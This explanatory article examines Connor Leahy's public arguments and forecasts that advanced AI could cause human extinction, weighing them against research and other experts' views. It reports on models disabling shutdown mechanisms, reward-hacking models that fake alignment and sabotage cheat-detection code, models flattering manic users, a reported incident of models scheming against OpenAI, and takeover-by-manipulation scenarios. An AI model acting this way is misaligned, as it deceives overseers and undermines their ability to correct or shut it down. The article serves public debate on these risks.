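# Connor Leahy's public warnings that advanced AI could cause human extinction

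## Who Connor Leahy is and what he said on CNN and the BBC

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur who has publicly argued since 2023 that AI more capable than people would probably escape human control and could drive humans extinct. He co-founded EleutherAI, a research collective that built freely available language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text). He then co-founded Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and led it until 2026. He is now US executive director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI.

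Leahy first had to decide whether to release a possibly dangerous AI model when he was a student. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI at first published only a small version and planned to release the larger ones in stages while it watched for misuse. Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to replicate the full model himself. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that the work took about 200 hours and cost him €600–800. Google lent him the computing power through a research programme. He promised to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

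A week later he had changed his mind. His copy had also turned out much weaker than the original. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports that it scored 109 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, against 8.6 for OpenAI's model (lower is better). He still withheld his copy, partly because someone might have used it as a shortcut to a stronger model. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 later that year.

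In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI as a chat server for people who wanted to build an open replica of OpenAI's GPT-3. EleutherAI says its GPT-NeoX-20B, from early 2022, was for a time the world's largest open-source language model. Leahy and Black left to run Conjecture, which they had started in 2022. In a farewell note that EleutherAI published, Leahy wrote that "the alignment problem is still far from being solved". In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, which he already advised.

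### The terms, and the statement of May 2023

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms both individual humans and groups of humans at essentially all tasks. Extinction risk, in this debate, means the chance that AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans. A system could escape human control without killing anyone, so arguing that humans will lose control of AI is only part of arguing that it will cause extinction.

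Leahy was one of hundreds of people who signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. The signatories, who included Nobel laureates and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no probability, date or policy proposal, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. It is good evidence that extinction had become a respectable worry in the field by mid-2023, but weak evidence for anything more specific, including most of what Leahy was telling television audiences that year.

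### 2 May 2023: Leahy and Marietje Schaake

ControlAI's page *Connor Leahy* lists the BBC, CNN and Fox News among his appearances. In 2023 he took part in two editions of *Amanpour and Company*, an interview programme presented by Christiane Amanpour, which the American public broadcaster PBS makes in collaboration with CNN.

Leahy was interviewed on 2 May because Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, and his research underlies much of today's AI. Amanpour quoted Hinton as saying it was "not inconceivable" that AI could lead to human extinction, and asked whether Leahy agreed. Leahy went further and called extinction "quite likely", according to the PBS transcript (2023).

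He then cited Hinton, fairly, as someone else who took the risk seriously, but the two men's estimates seem to differ. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts Hinton's at 10–20%. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has put the odds of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Leahy gave Amanpour no number, but few people would describe a one-in-ten chance as quite likely, so Hinton's estimate does not fully support Leahy's claim.

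When Amanpour asked how AI could do such a thing, Leahy began by saying that Google, OpenAI and others had written the aim of building "god-like intelligence" into their founding documents. He meant a system better than people at every kind of reasoning, more creative, and in time better at physical tasks too. His claim overstates the documents. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined its goal as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is nearer to AGI than to superintelligence. Leahy's conclusion depends on the stronger goal. If anyone built something vastly more intelligent than the human race, he said, "I don't expect that to end well."

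Most of the interview was about why AI developers might be unable to control what they build. Leahy explained that programmers of ordinary software spell out how to solve a problem, while AI developers have only examples of what they want and use supercomputers to "grow" a program that produces it. Amanpour found this hard to follow and asked how people could make these machines without knowing how they work. Leahy compared it to breeding a bacterium that makes better milk. Someone can try many bacteria, keep the best, breed those and repeat, all without understanding their genes. Similarly, he said, an AI system is a box with billions of knobs, which a supercomputer keeps turning until the box does what its makers want. The makers then have settings that work but little idea what any one knob means.

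This is a sound, if loose, account of training for a general audience. Training mostly adjusts one set of numbers step by step rather than picking winners from a crowd of rival programs, though Leahy did say the comparison was inexact. His summary that the systems are "complete black boxes" was too strong even then, since researchers had already traced some small mechanisms inside language models. Nobody could inspect a large model and establish what it would do in a new situation, and he needed only that more modest claim.

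He named translation, medicine, the study of proteins and coding assistants as real uses of AI, and he agreed that a system superior to humans in every respect could probably solve problems that humans cannot, such as hunger. But he objected that far more people were making AI more powerful than were working on alignment. He estimated that the first group included tens of thousands of engineers and scientists, and guessed that fewer than 200 people worked full-time on alignment.

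Leahy also did not claim to know whether anyone could still stop the AI race. He had signed the March 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for six months, and had pushed for a longer pause. The laboratories carried on because, in his view, nobody had informed the public. As a first step, he wanted parliaments to make the heads of the laboratories testify under oath about how dangerous they thought their work was. When Amanpour raised the example of CERN, the particle physics laboratory that governments run jointly, Leahy said he would love to see AGI research under that kind of control. He added that many small AI applications posed no significant risk.

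Leahy said that selling a sandwich to the public involved more regulation than building a potentially god-like intelligence. He added that anyone with a billion dollars and a supercomputer could do cutting-edge work and release it on the internet, and that no one could stop them. He spoke from some experience, since in 2019 only his own second thoughts had kept his copy of GPT-2 off the internet, and EleutherAI later published far larger models without needing anyone's permission.

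Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had moved to Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, spoke next. She rejected the idea that AI occupied "entirely a lawless space". She said discrimination is still illegal when a company does it with software, but it is hard to detect because the companies hold nearly all the knowledge of how their products work. The European Union was also in the last stages of negotiating its AI Act, which would impose duties according to the risk of each use, such as screening job applicants or detecting fraud.

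Leahy was right that no European or American law then required a licence to train a powerful model, though Schaake was also right that plenty of law governed what people did with one. Leahy's 2023 claim that "there is nothing" is no longer true of Europe, because the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and it now covers the developers of the most capable general-purpose models as well as particular uses.

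Schaake also objected to the word "god-like". She said AI's effects do not fall from heaven but are "sought after, designed, improved, tested by people over and over again". She worried that talk of gods obscures responsibility by making a company's decisions sound like fate. Leahy could accept all of this, and his own proposal to question executives under oath assumes it. But her objection has some merit, because his presentation moved quickly from what particular firms had chosen to do to what an all-powerful machine would do to everyone.

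She did not contradict him about the danger. She said she had no way of knowing what the experts inside the companies knew, and wanted public leaders to find out. If those experts really believed they were risking the end of civilisation, she found it "preposterous" that they kept going, and she thought letters and resignations fell well short of a change in behaviour. Her own priorities were discrimination, disinformation and the power of private companies over political questions, which she saw as reasons to act at once, whatever one believed about extinction.

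### 27 July 2023: the panel

Amanpour brought Leahy back in July with three guests who were more hopeful than he was: Nina Schick, an adviser on AI and author of a book on deepfakes; Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science; and Priya Lakhani, who ran the education technology company CENTURY Tech and advised the British government. Amanpour asked each of them what kept them awake at night.

Schick answered first and argued against the position she expected Leahy to take. She said much of the debate had been about AI taking over by itself, and she wanted to separate that "hypothetical scenario" from the reality that people decide. In the PBS (2023) transcript, Leahy agreed with her about agency but kept his conclusion. He said machines taking control was "the default outcome unless we take our agency" and choose, as a society, to go a different way.

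Leahy was therefore predicting what would happen if companies and governments carried on as they were, a condition that is easy to miss in a short clip. Schick's point that humans make the decisions doesn't answer that forecast, because Leahy thought humans were currently making the wrong ones. It does count against fatalism, but Leahy was campaigning for new laws, so he was hardly a fatalist. They disagreed about whether ordinary commercial and political decisions would make AI safe without a deliberate change of course.

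He explained the default by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A couple of million years ago, he said, the common ancestor of both split into two branches, and one developed a brain roughly three times larger. That branch goes to the moon and builds nuclear weapons, and the other lives entirely at its mercy. (Biologists usually date the split to six million years ago or more, which does not affect the point.) In the May interview, he had said that a vastly superior intelligence would end badly but had not said why. The comparison was his explanation, because humans gained power over chimpanzees through greater ability and did not need to hate them.

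The comparison is limited because chimpanzees did not design, train or test humans, whereas AI developers do all of this with their systems before release and can in principle choose what they build. This is Schick's point again, and its strength depends on how well alignment works. The comparison is also better evidence for loss of control than for extinction. Chimpanzees are endangered, but they still exist, and what happens to them depends on how much humans care. Leahy needed a further argument about what goals a superintelligence would have to get from "at their mercy" to "all dead", and he did not make one on this programme.

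Hall, the bluntest of the three, reminded the others of the dot-com crash. She doubted that the companies had worked out how to make money and thought the technology was less good than its makers said. She said there was "a lot of scaremongering" and that generative AI could do things that looked amazing but was "actually very dumb", because it was "just natural language processing and predictive text". Schick agreed that AI systems at the time were not sentient and did not understand what they produced.

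Leahy did not get to answer this directly, because the conversation moved on to jobs. But he had already said in May that the companies were not trying to build just an autocomplete system. He feared what they were working towards, so a description of the 2023 products could not show whether he was right. Schick said that whether the machine really understands is "neither here nor there", because its outputs could already transform the labour market. The same reasoning applies to danger, which depends much more on what a system can do than on whether it understands the work in some deeper sense.

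"Very dumb" now looks like a poor judgement of what language models could do. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed about primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers in which none divides another. Jared Lichtman, a leading expert on such sets, said the proof belonged in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume of the most beautiful proofs. Hall's financial doubts are harder to settle. By September 2026 Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios, but valuations are also high during a bubble.

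Hall also disagreed about what to tackle first. With elections coming in Britain and the United States, she wanted fast action on disinformation and slower, global regulation of AI as it developed. She compared early AI to the first cars, when someone had to walk in front with a lamp and lawmakers could not have foreseen what traffic would need a century later. This is a sensible argument against writing detailed rules too soon, but it is weaker if nobody would survive to correct the mistake, as Leahy argues would be the case with superintelligence. The two agreed about the near-term dangers. When Amanpour asked whether people were playing with fire, Leahy said "absolutely" and described criminals who copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio, telephone the victim's grandparents and ask for money.

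Lakhani answered the opening question by saying she worried most that humanity might fail to use AI's benefits. Her examples were software that spots cancers on scans where hospitals lack radiologists, with a human checking the result, and personal tuition in a country short of 40,000 teachers. Leahy could accept all of this, because he had said in May that small applications carried little risk. Their views would conflict only if the benefits required the same general and ever more capable systems that he wanted to stop, and neither of them discussed whether they did. Lakhani also gave the panel's clearest account of why Hinton and others had become alarmed. She explained that older AI did a single task, like chess, while newer models apply what they learn from one task to others, and copies can share that learning in a way that human pupils cannot. She thought people should be excited about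 AI and also "a bit terrified", and said she and Leahy had been talking off air about the danger of four or five companies holding so much power.

Amanpour then played a clip of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling Congress that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong". Leahy agreed and credited Altman with unusual candour, saying he could not recall an oil executive in the 1970s asking governments to regulate the industry because of climate change. But he advised that with people in power, one should "watch the hands, not the mouth", and asked why Altman kept building if he was so concerned. He said he would put the same question to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He did not accuse them of lying; perhaps they thought the danger was smaller or further off than he did.

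Hall answered Leahy's question with "exactly" but drew nearly the opposite lesson. Leahy thought the executives' warnings were true and their conduct was reckless, while Hall suspected that the warnings, like the product, were exaggerated. Warning of catastrophe while continuing to build is consistent with both views, so the executives' conduct can't show which is right. The dispute returned in September 2026, when Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, wrote publicly that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios reported that many people took his post for either a public-relations blunder or fear marketing ahead of the share offering. Marketing seems an odd explanation for a post admitting that the company had no plan.

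On jobs, Amanpour played a clip of Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who expected some work to disappear and new work to replace it, as happened with the personal computer. Leahy thought the precedent was misleading. The steam engine, he said, removed one bottleneck in production, the supply of raw energy, and that made the remaining human contributions, such as planning and invention, more valuable. Computers removed the bottleneck of calculation, which had been the job of people called "computers". Each time, people moved to work the machines could not yet do. But humans do only a finite number of things, he argued, and if machines come to do all of them better and more cheaply, businesses competing in a market will use the machines instead.

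Hall replied that history showed short-term losers and long-term gains. She expected a four-day week, with more time for raising children and caring for others. Her appeal to history does not answer Leahy's argument, which was about why that pattern might stop. Her point about care is stronger. She thought people in Japan had accepted robots looking after the elderly, but doubted that people in Britain would. If customers specifically want a human being, a machine cannot take that job by being cheaper, though it is unclear how much employment this would protect. Schick and Lakhani argued about what governments should do in the meantime. Schick thought it was time to consider a universal basic income, while Lakhani leaned towards lifelong education. Leahy's point here was about economic replacement, which could happen without human extinction.

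He connected the two at the end of the programme, when Amanpour asked about people who fall in love with chatbots. Her example was Denise Valenciano, a 30-year-old in San Diego who left her boyfriend within two months of downloading the companion app Replika. Leahy said chatbots were infinitely patient and had no needs of their own, which made them very good at manipulating people. He expected existential risk to look more like a good catfishing scam, in which someone wins a victim's trust under a false identity, than like the "evil terminators pouring out of a factory" that people tended to imagine when they discussed it with him. He expected charm, clever negotiation, and systems that make their companies billions of dollars "until the CEO is no longer needed".

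In this scenario, humans could lose control without a fight. Managers hand decisions to an AI system because it makes them money, and at some point they can no longer take those decisions back. In a later experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was often more persuasive than human participants who had an incentive to persuade, both when it steered people towards correct answers and when it misled them. That makes the manipulation in the scenario plausible, but it doesn't show whether a system would use such skill for its own purposes. Leahy also did not say how a company without a human chief executive would lead to human extinction.

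None of the other guests challenged him on it. Schick said that apps had already overtaken the film *Her*, in which a man falls for a voice assistant, and predicted that everyone would soon rely on a personal AI as they do on a smartphone. Lakhani joked that Valenciano was really in a relationship with eight billion people, since her chatbot had learned from the internet.

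## His argument and timelines in podcasts and later interviews

A month before the July 2023 panel, Leahy told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg why a superintelligence would kill people rather than simply take charge of them, which he did not explain on the panel. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), he asked listeners to imagine an AI that happened to like building obelisks. It would dig up mountains for the rock, and people, who have nuclear weapons, would object. The AI would therefore get rid of them, as people who dam a valley drown the ants there without hating ants. Leahy admitted that obelisks were a silly example, but his point was that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so an AI with no feelings about people could still have a reason to remove them.

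That is the conclusion of a longer argument that Leahy has been making in podcasts and interviews for more than three years. By 2026 the argument had six steps.

### The six steps

1. Developers grow AI from data; they do not write it. Leahy had told Amanpour this in 2023, and he repeated it in Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, from November 2024.

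2. The developers do not understand what they have grown. The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025), a podcast episode with Leahy and his fellow campaigner Nate Soares, compared a trained model to the cell of an unknown creature: researchers can see plenty going on inside but cannot tell what it means.

3. Training by reward produces systems that pursue their goals ruthlessly. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system when it succeeds, so that it does more of whatever worked. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, broadcast in August 2026, Leahy compared this to giving a dog treats. He said such systems become "extremely sociopathic" because they care only about the reward.

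4. The companies are aiming for autonomous systems that beat humans at everything. In Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* ("AI researcher sounds the alarm"), a German interview, he described the goal as AI that needs no supervision and is more competent than all of humanity combined.

5. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that build better ones in turn, could make the last stage fast. Leahy told Democracy Now! that once an AI is as good as the best engineers, its owner can run a million copies day and night to develop its successor.

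6. People would then face an adversary, not a tool. There would be millions or billions of copies, all able to outcompete humans, and nobody would know how to control them.

Few researchers would dispute the first step of Leahy's argument. The fourth was an overstatement when he presented it to Amanpour in 2023, but it is now much closer to the truth. In August 2026 the technology newsletter Platformer quoted Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as wanting to deliver "superintelligence to everyone". Most of the disagreement concerns the second, third and sixth steps.

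### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Leahy has barely changed the first two steps of his argument. When he told Greenberg that researchers had "no idea" how the systems worked, Greenberg suggested this was an exaggeration. Leahy agreed and changed the phrase to "basically no idea".

In 2023 he explained ruthlessness differently, with little reference to training by reward. He compared AI systems to speedrunners, people who replay a video game for years to finish it a fraction of a second faster. He said most people try for a while and then settle for what they have, whereas developers build AI to keep improving its score. Greenberg replied that people are fairly safe because they have many competing drives, and that an Olympic athlete would not destroy the world to win a race. Leahy asked whether the athlete would trample an ants' nest for a gold medal, and Greenberg said of course.

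This shows only that indifference would be dangerous, which Greenberg had not denied. Leahy also conceded that someone could perhaps build a "lazy" AI, or one that disliked killing people, but said that nobody knew how. His forecast therefore depends on researchers not learning how to build such an AI, though they might.

In 2023, Leahy put much less emphasis on recursive self-improvement. He was more worried about AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it could plan, search the web, save notes and choose its next action. When he started an early version, its example goal was to make as much money as possible. He told Clearer Thinking that "AutoGPT-type systems are the way I expect the world to end", though he thought the 2023 version was too weak to be dangerous. Greenberg suggested that a system might first make itself more powerful. Leahy thought this was very likely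 but unnecessary, because a thousand copies of a sociopathic John von Neumann, the great twentieth-century mathematician, could probably destroy the world. He was right that companies would turn chatbots into agents, which now write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

The biggest change was in how long he thought it would take to make AI safe. In 2023 he guessed that the world's best physicists could understand neural networks in about ten years if they gave up string theory. He also had a technical plan at Conjecture called cognitive emulation. The company hoped to build systems that reasoned only in steps a human could follow and recorded why they reached each conclusion. He said this would not have solved alignment, since a system asked to do something harmful could do even more harm than the user requested, but that people could have used it carefully for research.

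By 2026 he had closed the company for lack of money. That summer he told Everlast AI that the problem might take all the best scientists 50 years to solve, and in Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy* he spoke of three generations.

His policy demands changed accordingly. In January 2024 he wanted an international limit on the computing power used in AI experiments, "at least for some time period", according to TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. A temporary limit makes sense if the science takes ten years, but if it takes 50 and superintelligence is less than five years away, only something like the ban he now proposes would be enough.

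Leahy also began to describe AI as more hostile. In 2023, the obelisk builder in his example was indifferent to humans rather than hateful. In 2026, he told Democracy Now! that companies were developing systems that "are not weapons. They are adversaries." An adversary usually has aims opposed to yours, while the ants in his valley example are just in the way. Leahy could reply that the difference would matter little to those harmed. But he used the present tense, and most people who use AI today still use it as a tool.

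### *The Compendium* and the race to AGI

Leahy published *The Compendium*, an online introduction to extinction risk, in late 2024 with Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Adam Shimi and Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI. He told the Future of Life Institute that he wanted to put scattered arguments in one place for readers without technical training, and to criticise people whom others in the field could not risk offending.

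*The Compendium* divides those racing to build AGI into five overlapping groups. Utopists believe they can create a wonderful future if they build it first, and Leahy put Anthropic and many people at OpenAI in this group. Big technology companies want power. Accelerationists think new technology is always good. Zealots, who are few, would welcome AI replacing humanity. Leahy said the opportunists had been working on blockchain before AI. He thought the utopists had started the race and the big companies now paid for most of it. He considered the companies more ruthless but easier to predict, and therefore easier to regulate.

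His interviewer, Gus Docker, raised the usual defence of racing, that China will build AGI if America does not. People often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Leahy said this description was mistaken, because if China builds an AGI that nobody can control, everyone dies, and if America races too, everyone dies slightly sooner.

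That follows only if nobody could control the first AGI. Anyone who thinks a careful developer has a reasonable chance of controlling it still has a reason to race. Leahy complained that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote an influential case for American leadership in AI, had dealt with alignment in about one sentence by saying we would muddle through. This was unfair because Aschenbrenner gave the subject a whole chapter, though he did expect us to muddle through. The argument about China therefore depends on how well anyone can understand and control these systems.

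### Can researchers read what is inside a model?

Researchers can read much more of a model's internal workings than they could in 2023. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, it considered possible rhymes before starting the second line. When it added two numbers, one path worked out the rough size of the total and another worked out the last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

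This supports another claim Leahy made to Greenberg, that a model's explanation of its reasoning may have nothing to do with what happened inside it. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team would shift its focus from explaining neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

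Leahy's claim in the German interview that "we know almost nothing" about the inner workings of AI models is therefore out of date. The more modest claim, that inspecting a large model cannot guarantee its behaviour, still holds. He often quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying we understand perhaps 3% of what goes on inside, but nobody has specified what the percentage measures.

He is less willing to believe the companies when they sound reassuring. When Democracy Now! asked him about Anthropic raising its estimate of misalignment risk that month from "very low" to "low", he replied that all such ratings were marketing. He may be right that they lack a firm scientific basis, but a company that only wanted to reassure people would be unlikely to have raised its estimate.

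### Does training by reward make AI ruthless?

Leahy said researchers had known this since the 1980s, but at that time they were still working out the basic methods of reinforcement learning on small problems. They later found many cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its makers wanted. In a well-known example from 2016, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to go in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race, because the score it was trained on was badly chosen. This kind of failure is very different from sociopathy.

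Later evidence is more favorable to Leahy's argument. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reward on tasks of the kind Anthropic uses in practice. The model learned to cheat, and it also started to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

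The same researchers found that they could prevent most of the other misbehaviour simply by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, although it still cheated. So reward training can produce something like what Leahy describes, but whether it does depends on details that developers can change. Developers also use rewards to teach models to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Leahy's "become" should be "can become", though even that possibility is alarming in a system that millions of people use.

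Understanding what people want does not solve the problem either. The Last Invention gave ChatGPT as an example. If asked, ChatGPT will say that someone showing signs of mania should get some sleep, but in long conversations with such people, it has sometimes told them that they were geniuses and that a conspiracy was suppressing them.

### Does greater ability mean loss of control?

In 2023, Greenberg raised the common objection that we can turn off an AI if it misbehaves. Leahy replied with the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing its off button, even if it has no wish to live. He thought a better answer was that companies would not want to press the button. In a 2026 interview with Everlast AI, he gave the example of trying to shut down Google, whose programs run on countless servers and whose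 lawyers would immediately go to court.

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research later tried a version of the coffee experiment in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before the problems were finished. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when their instructions told them not to interfere with it. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) found that the models they tested stopped resisting when the instructions made it clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Confusion about conflicting orders explains at least some of the behaviour. Leahy would probably reply that his argument only assumes the robot has a task, and doesn't require a survival instinct.

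These experiments involved models that people could easily overpower. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied what happens when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They had language models of different strengths play four games of deception and detection, then estimated the results for a skill gap at which the stronger player would win about ten in eleven games of chess. At that gap, the weaker side would succeed in about 52% of debates but only 9–14% of the other games, which included finding a hidden flaw in computer code.

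Greater ability therefore makes oversight harder, as Leahy says, but how much harder depends on the oversight arrangement, which developers can choose. His argument holds only if every feasible arrangement would fail against a superintelligence, and no experiment on today's models can establish that. He admits he doesn't know where the danger begins. When Joel Beasley of Modern CTO asked him to draw the line between current AI and superintelligence, Leahy compared the industry to someone driving in thick fog who knows there is a cliff ahead.

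Leahy said that AI systems had worked together undetected for months in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. His account broadly matches that of Platformer, which described models scheming against the company over a similar period. When he went on TechCrunch's *Equity* podcast in September, *Superintelligence is coming. Should we let it?* introduced the conversation with recent safety incidents.

### His dated forecasts

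As a young man, Leahy expected AGI to become a serious problem in 2040 or 2050 at the earliest. GPT-2 changed his mind in 2019. In the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets*, from early 2023, he said AI progress had surprised him so often that he had stopped waiting for the next surprise and adopted short timelines. He thought AGI needed between two and five more insights, each about as hard as inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He would not say what they were, in case it helped someone build AGI, so nobody can check his reasoning.

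He gave his most precise probabilities in that interview, though he called them his "joke timeline". The table below lists them with his other dated forecasts.

| When and where | What he said | Falls due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023, Future of Life Institute | AGI: 30% "in like the next four or five years" | 2027–28 | Not yet due |
| Same interview | AGI: 50% "by like 2030, or like 2035" and "99% by 2100" | 2030–35; 2100 | Not yet due |
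| Same interview | AGI: "1% has already happened, but we haven't noticed yet" | At once | No evidence that it had |
| June 2023, Clearer Thinking | "in the next two years, you will have as much or more progress" as in the last two | June 2025 | Due, and broadly right |
| Same interview | "more progress than the years before" in each of the next two two-year periods | June 2027; June 2029 | Not yet due |
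| Same interview | "in the next couple of years", either "we all just die", or AI slows down or comes under government control, or laboratories build partly aligned systems | About June 2025 | Due; the first did not happen |
| January 2024, TIME | "We might have one year, two years, five years" | January 2025, 2026 and 2029 | Two dates have passed without catastrophe |
| Same interview | "I don't think we have 10 years" | January 2034 | Not yet due |
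| Mid-2026, Everlast AI | Superintelligence within five years, "probably the earlier half" | About the end of 2028 | Not yet due |
| Same interview | Fast recursive self-improvement: "quite possible within the next 18 months" | Around the turn of 2027–28 | Not yet due |
| Same interview | "maybe 10% that it's already too late" | At once | Nobody can tell yet |

His forecast of rapid progress is the most accurate of those whose dates have passed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best GPT-4 system scored 39% in 2023. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored more than 80% on a selected part of it. There is no unit for comparing that gain with the progress of the previous two years, but AI kept improving when many people in 2023 had expected it to stall.

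The three-way forecast is much less impressive, because almost anything short of a complete halt would have fitted one of its possibilities. The *TIME* forecast is also hard to prove wrong, since "might have one year" remains true if the year passes safely. Leahy did once tell Docker that he would probably accept a set of bets if someone else wrote them.

Leahy probably gave the German interview with the 18-month warning in June or July 2026, which would put the deadline around the end of 2027. A transcript site dates the interview to 1 October 2025, which would put the deadline in April 2027, but that date is almost certainly wrong. In the interview, Leahy has already closed Conjecture and joined ControlAI, which he announced in March 2026, and he discusses the American government's withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model that summer.

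The video's title presents "We still have 18 months!" as Leahy's words, but he was less certain than that. When the host asked when he would consider the die cast, Leahy replied that recursive self-improvement would probably be the point of no return if it happened as fast as he expected, and that this was "quite possible" within 18 months. If it was slow, "then it's not over yet". In the same answer, he put the chance that it was already too late at 30–40%, then 20%, then 10–20%, and finally 10%.

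Leahy's timelines no longer look unusual. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its own in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports a unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is, if anything, slightly earlier than Leahy's guess for superintelligence. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

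Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, was more cautious earlier in 2026. He reviewed the evidence that AI progress was accelerating and found it impressive but less decisive than it first appeared, partly because models still struggled with complicated real-world tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test the research group Epoch AI published in October, gives some support to that caution. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and the other 2%. Newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

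None of these forecasts gives a date for extinction. Leahy told Everlast AI that humanity would lose control well before everyone died, and that the interval might be one year or 20. In the meantime, he said, people might "hang around for a while maintaining infrastructure until the robots are ready".

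## What he told lawmakers in Britain and the United States

Leahy has spoken to British and American lawmakers mostly in private. At the end of his August 2026 interview on Democracy Now!, Amy Goodman gave him 20 seconds to say what he had told Congress "in your testimony". He replied "Basically, exactly what I told you", then talked about the people he meets there. Testimony normally means a statement to a committee at a hearing, and no record of Leahy giving one to Congress has come to light. ControlAI's page about its American work mentions only briefings, so Goodman was probably using the word loosely.

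ControlAI says in its profile of Leahy that he has "briefed" the governments of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but it gives no dates and doesn't name anyone he met. A House of Lords committee investigated large language models in 2023, when he was running an AI company in London. UK Parliament's *Large language models* lists Google DeepMind and the German company Aleph Alpha among the witnesses. There is no known oral or written evidence from Leahy to that committee or any other at Westminster.

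He has formally testified twice in Canada, and both committees published transcripts. The transcripts are probably the best guide to what he says in private meetings elsewhere, since he told Goodman that he makes the same argument to Congress as to her viewers.

### His evidence in Canada

Leahy first appeared on 1 December 2025, before a Canadian House of Commons committee on privacy and ethics. He was still running Conjecture and brought its chief technology officer, Gabriel Alfour, who had also helped found ControlAI. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025), Leahy asked Canada to publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause human extinction, start negotiating an international ban, and prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on Canadian soil.

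In April 2026 he spoke to a Canadian Senate committee, this time as ControlAI's US director. According to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), he repeated the first two requests and replaced the third with a call for closer monitoring and emergency planning. Senator Donna Dasko asked what a superintelligence would want, since it would not share human goals such as wealth or prestige. "The true answer is we don't know," Leahy said. He expected AI systems with different tasks to compete for resources and for political and military power. When Dasko asked how they could take control of a democracy, he told her to imagine that every citizen had a personal KGB agent who could persuade, bribe or blackmail them.

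Most of the senators seemed more frightened than sceptical. The chair, Larry Smith, said he had to take a blood pressure pill. Paula Simons said she did not believe in the "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. She questioned the other witness, the law professor Emily Laidlaw, instead of Leahy.

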